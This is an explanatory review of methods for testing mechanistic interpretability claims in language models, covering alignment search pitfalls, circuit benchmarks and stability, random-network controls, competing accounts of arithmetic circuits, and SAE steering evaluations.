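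On the pronoun task, false successes had activations closer to normal at the point of intervention than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen were better able to tell the two apart by looking further downstream. They ran the model again while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer then collapses, the intervention depended on abnormal activity.

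In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on abnormal activity by this measure. The main exception came from Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers prevented DAS from using the direction it had first found and the direction of greatest variation, 49 of its 154 remaining successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious.

The low rates are reassuring only about some kinds of pathway. The same measure detected 80 to 94% of false successes through the more visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only their combination was abnormal. Other versions of the measure detected such combinations better in some models, but none was reliable everywhere.

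### Any algorithm can fit if the alignment is flexible enough

The definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated translations between a network and an algorithm than the rotations that DAS uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can take any reversible form, a network that solves a task fits every algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

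- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The Stanford group's example of adding three digits shows roughly how this works. Because each input has its own activations, a complicated enough translation can act as a lookup table. It can map the activations for (1, 2, 3) to a 3 in a slot labelled $x+y$, even if the network never adds those two digits. The experimenter replaces this 3 with the 9 from (4, 5, 6) and translates back. The new combination need not match any real input, so the translation can map it to any unused activations that make the network output 12. Doing this for every combination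 gives an IIA of 100%. An algorithm that adds $y$ and $z$ first would fit equally well, because the translation supplies the intermediate sum that the experimenter attributes to the network.

The theorem does not guarantee that anybody can find such a translation from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained a reversible neural network to do the translation for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm they aligned with the models first determines the order in which the names appear, then chooses the right person. The alignment reached 100% IIA even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

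The largest Pythia model the researchers tested started to learn the task around training step 3,000. With a sufficiently flexible translation, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. With a rotation, the fit broadly followed the model's accuracy and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. The researchers think this suggests linear representations, but say they can't formally justify the inference. They call this a dilemma because nonlinear translations make the test too easy, but forbidding them could hide what the network does.

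Flexible alignments also lose information about where a computation happens. On the Stanford group's puzzle about matching pairs, rotations fitted the first layers of a small network much better than the third, but the flexible alignment fitted all the layers almost perfectly.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a strict limit on the alignment may leave several explanations possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues in Grenoble studied a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search for explanations exhaustively. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

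They found 85 circuits that give the right answers on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 placements that had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

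The 159 placements are more worrying than the 45,543 explanations because they also passed interchange interventions, while the explanations only had to match the neurons' values in normal runs. But XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so few swaps can expose a wrong algorithm. A richer task would provide more tests, and training a network on several logic functions at once did reduce the number of explanations, at least up to four functions.

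As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count the explanations for a language model this way, so it is unclear whether the variety of tasks it performs would reduce their number.

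### What the safeguards cost

Restricting the alignment to linear maps rules out the lookup tables in Sutter and colleagues' proof. But researchers then have to assume that the network encodes its variables linearly, and will miss any encoded nonlinearly, as in the "onion" codes of some recurrent networks. The restriction is also not enough on its own, because the diagonal in the two-neuron example is linear, and so were the directions through which DAS exploited the planted pathways.

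Researchers could instead prefer the simplest explanation. But in the XOR experiments, more than one circuit had the fewest parts, and a network may not use the simplest method available. Researchers could also accept a more complicated alignment only if it improves the fit, but they would then have to decide how much improvement justifies the added complexity. They faced the same question with probes and never agreed on an answer.

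Testing on new inputs is more useful, provided they are different enough. Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignments worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from training. Similarly, in Stanford's Alpaca study, alignments found in an untrained network failed in every new setting. But a model may use different mechanisms for different inputs, so an explanation that fails to transfer could still be correct for the inputs it was meant to cover.

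Running the same test on an untrained network measures how well the alignment can solve the task by itself. If interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% with random weights, a score of 100% on the trained model is not evidence of what it has learned. This control takes extra computation and can't detect a dormant pathway that forms during training, because the untrained network won't have it.

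### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct test of a method such as DAS would use networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. The method should recover the real mechanism and reject planted alternatives, including those in which only the combination of activations is unusual. Liu and Chen took a first step by penalising DAS on GPT-2 small for producing unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the more visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, nearly all its remaining successes were still false.

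Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model works, so researchers need evidence from methods that could fail for different reasons. Makelov and colleagues combined such evidence to argue that the residual stream encodes name order. Earlier circuit analysis had shown which attention heads send this signal and which receive it. Besides using DAS, the researchers calculated the direction that most shifts the receiving heads' attention between the two names, without training anything to change the final answer. Patching along this direction also reversed the model's preference on average and changed 45.1% of answers.

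When two explanations still fit, researchers have to find an input or intervention for which the explanations predict different outputs. If none exists even in principle, the explanations differ only in how they describe the network.

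## How should a claimed circuit be tested?

Researchers judge a circuit partly by the standards of the field they came from, so the same circuit can meet one group's standards and fail another's. In NLP, a new method has to beat established baselines on a shared benchmark. Researchers trained in causal inference want an explanation to predict what happens when they intervene on the model. Neuroscientists expect statistical controls and results that replicate, since brain imaging has produced some false discoveries.

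### A benchmark for circuits and variables

Researchers have often tested new methods on only one or two tasks, using measures they chose themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether methods are improving. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). The team included people from Northeastern, Stanford, the Technion, MIT, Brown and Amsterdam. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model holds one variable of a proposed algorithm, such as the carried digit in an addition.

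The tasks include the Mary and John sentences, sums of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The researchers chose the first two because they were already well studied, and the others because hardly anyone had studied them. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. Every prompt has a fixed partner prompt for activation patching. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

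To score a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with activations from the partner prompt. They then measure $m$, the logit of the original prompt's right answer minus the logit of the partner's. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component replaced. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the circuit. Then $f$ is 4.5/6, or 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference.

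This score depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plot it as a curve. The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), where zero is best.

For example, let $f$ be 0.5 with 10% of the connections, 1.2 with 50% and 1 with all of them. Joining these points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.85 × 0.4 + 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.89 and a CMD of 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. The value of 1.2 means that the circuit with 50% of the connections favors the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, because it leaves out components that work against that answer. This raises the CPR but makes the CMD worse.

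The table shows the CMD for some of the methods. For the last column, the researchers trained a model to contain a known circuit. The score in that column is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | Recovery of a known circuit |
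|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs did best overall. EAP-IG is the Amsterdam researchers' improvement on edge attribution patching (EAP). Patching each connection exactly did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. This method is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it can miss how connections act together because it tests them one at a time.

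The last column is a reason for caution, because information flow routes, the Barcelona method that doesn't intervene on the model, matched the winning method at recovering the known circuit but scored much worse on faithfulness. Methods that use the partner prompts have an advantage on the faithfulness test, which makes the same kind of replacement. But one known circuit isn't enough to show which ranking to trust.

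A good score shows only that a circuit reproduces the model's outputs, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls behavioural faithfulness. The paper reserves "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose intermediate steps also match the model's.

MIB's second track tests intermediate steps with interchange interventions. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, replacing the carried digit with the zero from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best across the tasks, as one might expect, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, which matches their weak results on the steering benchmark AxBench. No method convincingly found the carried digit. The highest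 accuracy at any layer was 65% in Llama, and Gemma's results were at chance. The models may not carry at all, or they may represent the digit in a nonlinear form.

### What outside teams added

The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task invited other researchers to improve on these results. Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the variable track.

The Munich team's best ensemble averaged three attribution methods with one that learns which connections it can prune. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A Technion team noticed that a connection could help on some prompts and hurt on others. They resampled the training data, discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign, and improved how they selected from the rest. Their CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG's in eight of nine tests, but on colour questions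 in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Many of the scores were already close to zero, which left little room for improvement, and Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best.

In the variable track, the entrants added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. In Llama, their simpler version raised average accuracy on a city's continent from 75% to 84%, on its country from 58% to 70% and on its language from 63% to 72%. The more flexible version did about as well. The leaderboard doesn't measure whether such methods find the variable in the model or learn it themselves. Arad and colleagues warn that they might learn it themselves, as the proof about flexible alignments suggests.

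### How much circuits vary

A benchmark normally scores one circuit per method, task and size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested whether a method would find the same circuit again. The three Grenoble researchers had earlier counted explanations for a small XOR network.

They first measured the exact effect of patching GPT-2 small's connections on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the average. This variation is not necessarily a fault, since a connection may matter more in some prompts than in others. The average can also be fairly precise. With a standard deviation of half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a circuit-finding method then applies a cut-off, so small errors can change which connections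 it includes.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the whole search on each and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also tried paraphrases and new prompts of the same kind. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2.

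| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. The results suggest that the general mechanism may survive rewording better than the list of individual connections survives resampling. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is a bad sign for work on larger models.

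Changing the method's settings could have a much bigger effect. On the greater-than task in Llama, one version of EAP-IG added up scores across prompts, replaced activations with averages, and produced a circuit of 28 connections. Another version took the median score, used activations from the partner prompts, and produced a circuit of 10. The overlap was 0.086, which means the circuits shared only three of their 35 distinct connections. Yet their answers differed from the full model's almost equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

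The other two tasks are weaker evidence. On the Mary and John sentences, the lowest overlap between circuits was 0.071, equivalent to one shared connection, but every circuit differed from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits explain the model poorly, their disagreement with each other matters less.

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. Their overlap measure counts every connection equally, so changes in less important connections could hide a stable core. They tested only EAP and its variants, but any method that averages scores and applies a cut-off could have the same problem.

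### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and testing 1,000 of them at the usual 5% threshold should produce about 50 false positives. The researchers had left out the correction for these false positives to show why it was needed.

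*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also from Grenoble, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Some directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A statistical correction should remove the correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem with probes, because even an untrained network passes on information about the words it receives. A probe that beats chance is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything.

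The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on networks with the same design but random weights. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on the trained model, while its best score on 20 random networks is 72%. If training made no difference, the trained model would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, or 4.8%. If one of the random networks had scored 86%, the trained model would have come second. The chance of coming first or second is 2 in 21, or 9.5%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

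A random network is often an easy baseline to beat because it can't do the task. Researchers can make the test harder by randomising only one part of the trained model or by using a copy saved partway through training. They can also shuffle the labels, much as in the control tasks for probes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the random-network control as a low bar, since two incompatible circuits could both pass it. This can happen because the tests are too weak to distinguish them, or because the network has several pathways that are each sufficient, as with the backup heads in the Mary and John circuit. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. Nobody can list them all for a language model, but researchers can at least report the circuits they get from resampled data and different settings.

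### Judging explanations by their virtues

Scientists in other fields also have to choose between theories that fit the same observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose judging explanations by the qualities that philosophers of science have identified in good theories. They give the example of two research teams that described contradictory mechanisms for how a network performs the same algorithmic task.

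Simplicity is one of these virtues. A researcher can measure it by the number of parts in an explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A circuit with few parts may still need a long description if each part does something complicated.

Unification means explaining several observations together. Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of 0.5. The probability of both is 0.25 if the explanation makes them independent, and 0.5 if it implies that they always occur together. The gain from linking them is $\log_2(0.5/0.25)$, or one bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define unification as the average gain of this kind over the observations that could occur.

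They also want explanations to be hard to vary. An explanation $E$ meets this condition if no small change to it would increase

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is its complexity. Adding a special case for every failed prediction may improve the fit, but it also makes the explanation more complex.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research highly for accuracy and for making claims that an experiment could refute. They rate it as middling on simplicity and poor on unification and appeal to general laws. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, without asking how it relates to others. The Brown researchers' work on a circuit that serves two tasks is an exception.

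They rate compact proofs most favourably. This method turns an explanation of a model into a mathematical guarantee about the model's accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, a proof that it is right at least 90% of the time is better than one that guarantees only 60%. A proof is also better if it needs less computation, so an explanation scores better if it is both accurate and simple. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

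These ratings are two people's judgements of whole methods rather than particular circuits. The virtues may also fail to favour one explanation over another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two explanations that are mirror images of each other, so any fair measure of simplicity has to rate them equally.

### What would satisfy all three fields

The two greater-than circuits show how a benchmark can fail to detect instability. They reproduced the model's answers about equally well, so their scores would barely differ on a benchmark based on those answers.

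A high MIB score doesn't make a circuit intelligible. MIB's formula gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for only about 1% of the area used to compute the score. Even 1% of GPT-2 small's connections is about 325, too many to keep in mind. The circuit track also doesn't require an explanation of what any of the connections do.

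Simplicity can also conflict with stability. If a circuit has six connections and a second run replaces one of them, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71, below the proposed threshold of 0.8. A circuit of 100 connections could have ten replaced and still pass, with an overlap of 90/110, or 0.82. Researchers therefore need to report which connections changed and how much they matter, as well as the overlap.

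A result that met all three fields' standards would need at least the following:

1. The researchers state the behaviour, the range of prompts and the proposed algorithm before the final test.
2. On new prompts, the circuit matches the full model better than circuits from established methods and random circuits of the same size.
3. The algorithm predicts the model's output when researchers swap intermediate results, including in cases where a rival algorithm predicts something else.
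4. The same analysis gives a clearly weaker result on untrained networks and with shuffled labels.
5. The main components and their roles persist when the researchers resample the data and change reasonable settings, and another team can reproduce them.

To satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi too, the researchers would have to describe the algorithm simply enough for a person to follow, and preferably show that its parts explain other behaviours.

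The original Mary and John circuit meets part of this standard, since its discoverers used it to predict a new kind of error. Mueller and colleagues later repeated the swaps on four of the circuit's inhibition heads and found further evidence that these heads carry separate signals for a name's position and identity. But the circuit had already failed some of its discoverers' removal tests.

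## Are neurons, directions or curved shapes the right unit of explanation?

A circuit is only as easy to understand as its components. Researchers can describe one in terms of neurons, directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds, or shapes such as circles, which span several directions. Addition is a good case for comparing these units because groups at the Technion and MIT studied it in some of the same models and explained it differently.

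### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, and kept the prompts the models answered correctly.

In the smaller Llama model, the researchers replaced the activation of each attention head and MLP layer with one from another calculation chosen at random. Few heads mattered, and each copied a number or the operator to the last position. MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards then produced the answer, which a linear probe could read reliably only from layer 16 on. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

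They then looked at single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the later layers to produce correct answers. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, fits all three.

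An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. A match required an overlap of at least 60% between the calculations that most activated the neuron and those the rule covers. The researchers chose the types by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the calculations that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other calculations fell less, so the rules predict which answers a neuron affects. But the faithfulness scores come from running the real neurons, so they don't show that a neuron following only its rule would work as well.

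When the model got a calculation wrong, slightly more neurons had a matching rule than when it got one right, but they gave the right answer a little less support. Nikankin and colleagues had also expected the model to make mistakes when too few rules applied.

### Addition as rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

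The activations for a number $a$ contained a straight line, along which larger numbers lay further out, and patterns that repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The researchers described them with

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 100\}$$

where the matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the model's activation space. A line combined with one circle traces out a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

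Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where 5 is. This gives the last digit of 15. On the circle with period 100, 7 and 8 are at 25.2 and 28.8 degrees, which add up to 54 degrees, the position of 15. This circle distinguishes 15 from 5 or 25, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 15 into 16. The circles with short periods help prevent such errors. Other researchers had found this method, called the Clock algorithm, in small transformers trained on modular addition.

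To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the values from their formula instead of a real activation. In GPT-J, a real activation for the first number raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34 on average, depending on the layer. The helix raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much, the nine directions of greatest variation by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal relevance, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any data.

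The helix was less successful outside addition and subtraction. It scored 5.16 on multiplying a number by 1.5, compared with 6.65 for the directions of greatest variation. It also did worse than those directions on integer division and a simple equation.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 4,587 neurons, 1% of the total, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with values from periodic formulas, about 75% of the performance remained. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, so this description of the neurons is much less compact than the helix.

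They could not find the step that combines the angles. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the network. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

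*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents the accounts as opposing views. The percentages cannot show which is right because they measure different things. The Technion's 96% measures how well a set of real components works without the others. MIT's 86% and 75% measure how well a formula can replace real activations, which is a harder test.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 8 follows one of the Technion's rules and also responds to one position on MIT's circle with period 10. The two accounts still differ on whether such neurons implement unrelated rules or parts of a single procedure.

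The best evidence so far comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included researchers from Northeastern, the Technion, Harvard, Stanford and the interpretability company Goodfire. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and gave it ordinary sums. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they located the calculation in the layer 18 MLP for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers alike.

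The model represents months and weekdays on circles, as Engels and colleagues at MIT had found for weekdays, but it doesn't appear to use those circles for the calculation. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Moving the result of a month question into a sum produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even when the model had given the wrong month, this method recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so the mistake often came from the conversion.

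Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that are active with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to the plane that contains the circle with the same period. If each neuron's contribution is drawn as an arrow in that plane, the group's arrows add up to one that points at the answer's position on the circle.

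Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers. "The answer is even" is a rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe, but here it is one part of a coordinated calculation.

This makes "unrelated rules" a poor description of addition in this layer, but it does not establish the full Clock account. The researchers had to make the circular signals ten times larger than normal to steer the answer reliably, and they tested this only for addition in one model. A collection of rules may still better explain multiplication and division, where the helix performed worse.

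The neurons do seem to serve more than one kind of prompt. In three Llama models, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a set of neurons shared across arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, the activations came from layers where a probe can already read the answer, so copying them may have supplied the answer instead of repairing the calculation.

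*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers another account. It identifies separate circuits for different digit positions and describes a unified understanding of basic arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### The case for sparse feature circuits

Arithmetic neurons are unusually easy to label. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of them can be faithful but explain very little. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues, including Belinkov and Bau, instead built circuits from SAE features, which are meant to have one meaning each.

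This could make circuits more useful for editing models as well as for understanding them. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies but relies partly on gender. A circuit of attention heads might show where the prediction comes from without separating gender from relevant information such as medical vocabulary. If a feature circuit had separate components for each, a researcher could delete the gender component and keep the other. The researcher wouldn't have to know in advance that gender was the problem, because SAEs learn their features without labels.

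The argument depends on whether the features are variables the model itself uses. The Harvard researchers showed that an SAE's design limits which concepts it can find. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), SAE features were no better than neurons at locating variables. SAEs also split curved shapes, such as the circle of weekdays, into several features, so a circuit that treated those features separately could miss the structure they share.

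### AxBench

If an SAE feature represents a concept, increasing it should make the model write about that concept. At Stanford, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used existing SAEs at two layers of each model. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of the SAE's features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

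The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method has to recognise whether a text contains the concept. In steering, the model follows ordinary instructions while the method tries to bring the concept into its answers. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

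$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero in any category makes the whole score zero, so a method can't succeed by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the instruction. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using five of ten instructions and tested it on the other five.

Most methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, which another language model helped write. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. The table shows averages over both models and all four layers. Random guessing scores 0.5 on detection, and the maximum steering score is 2.

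| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one learned direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

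Prompting steered best, and its lead was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model, where it scored about 1.07. But a prompt does not pick out any component of the network, so its success does not help decide which unit is right. ReFT-r1 and the difference of averages both beat the SAEs, and all three methods steer along one direction per concept. The results are therefore evidence against these SAE features, not against directions in general.

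The probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept and among the worst at producing one, which shows how different the two tasks are. Some caution is warranted about the detection scores, because a method that only counts words reached 0.914. Much of the detection task evidently requires only spotting the right vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their automatically generated labels, which often described single words instead of broader ideas. For the smaller model, the researchers also had to use SAEs trained on a version that had not learned to follow instructions. But using labelled examples to choose features greatly improved detection without improving steering, so a feature that recognises a concept well is not necessarily good for steering.

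### Two replies in defence of SAEs

Belinkov's group at the Technion blamed poor steering with SAEs on the choice of features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers should choose features by their effect on the model's output. They project a feature's direction onto the vocabulary to find the words it should promote. Their output score compares those words with the feature's effect on the model's predictions.

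The researchers steered Gemma 2 models with different features and had them continue 50 text openings by up to 20 tokens. Discarding features with low output scores increased the average rate of words related to the concept, even in later layers. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of features at random. The output score is a sensible correction to choosing features by what activates them. However, the score and the measure of success both depend on related words, so some agreement between them is expected.

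*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe tended to steer about equally well. An SAE may have split one concept among these features, in which case the group would be a better unit of explanation than any single feature.

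In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) at the Technical University of Denmark replaced the automatic labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag with features that were active on posts carrying it, kept up to 50 of the best matches, and used them to steer the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

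On several forums, the SAEs scored about as well on AxBench's measure as LoRA had in the Stanford study, but still scored below prompting. Filtering by the Technion's output score helped only modestly, and SAEs that used fewer features at a time did not steer much better than the others.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score came from Stanford's concepts, whereas the SAEs were tested on simpler topics with only the best-matched features. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the topics were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the new labels mostly closed the gap between SAEs and prompting on the rating for the concept alone, while the old labels had not. That supports their claim that the old labels hid what the features do. But they failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

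Their examples show why a feature can have the right label and still get a low score. With its "China" feature turned up, the model recommended Beijing when asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The concept was present, but the answer scored zero because it didn't follow the instruction. In other cases, the judge probably scored the answer wrongly. With a "cavalry" feature turned up, the model wrote about a horse, but the judge gave it no credit for the concept.

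### A code based on size

Circles and helices are curved, but they lie in flat subspaces of a few dimensions. DAS can therefore find the plane that contains a circle, just as it can find a single direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark's result counts against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is one direction, but not against the weaker form, which also allows flat subspaces of several dimensions.

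Stanford researchers Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts and colleagues reported in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) that small recurrent networks distinguished positions in a sequence by the magnitude of the stored vectors instead of their direction.

A decimal number works similarly. Adding 4, 0.7 and 0.02 stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 in order as 4.72. To read the second digit, one has to subtract the 4 and then look at the remainder on a smaller scale. All three digits lie on the same line, so swapping the value along that line changes them together, and no rotation can separate them. Researchers call this kind of code an "onion" code because it is layered.

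The finding rules out directions or flat subspaces as a universal unit for neural networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a recurrent network has to compress all its earlier input into one state. A transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a sequence into a single vector.

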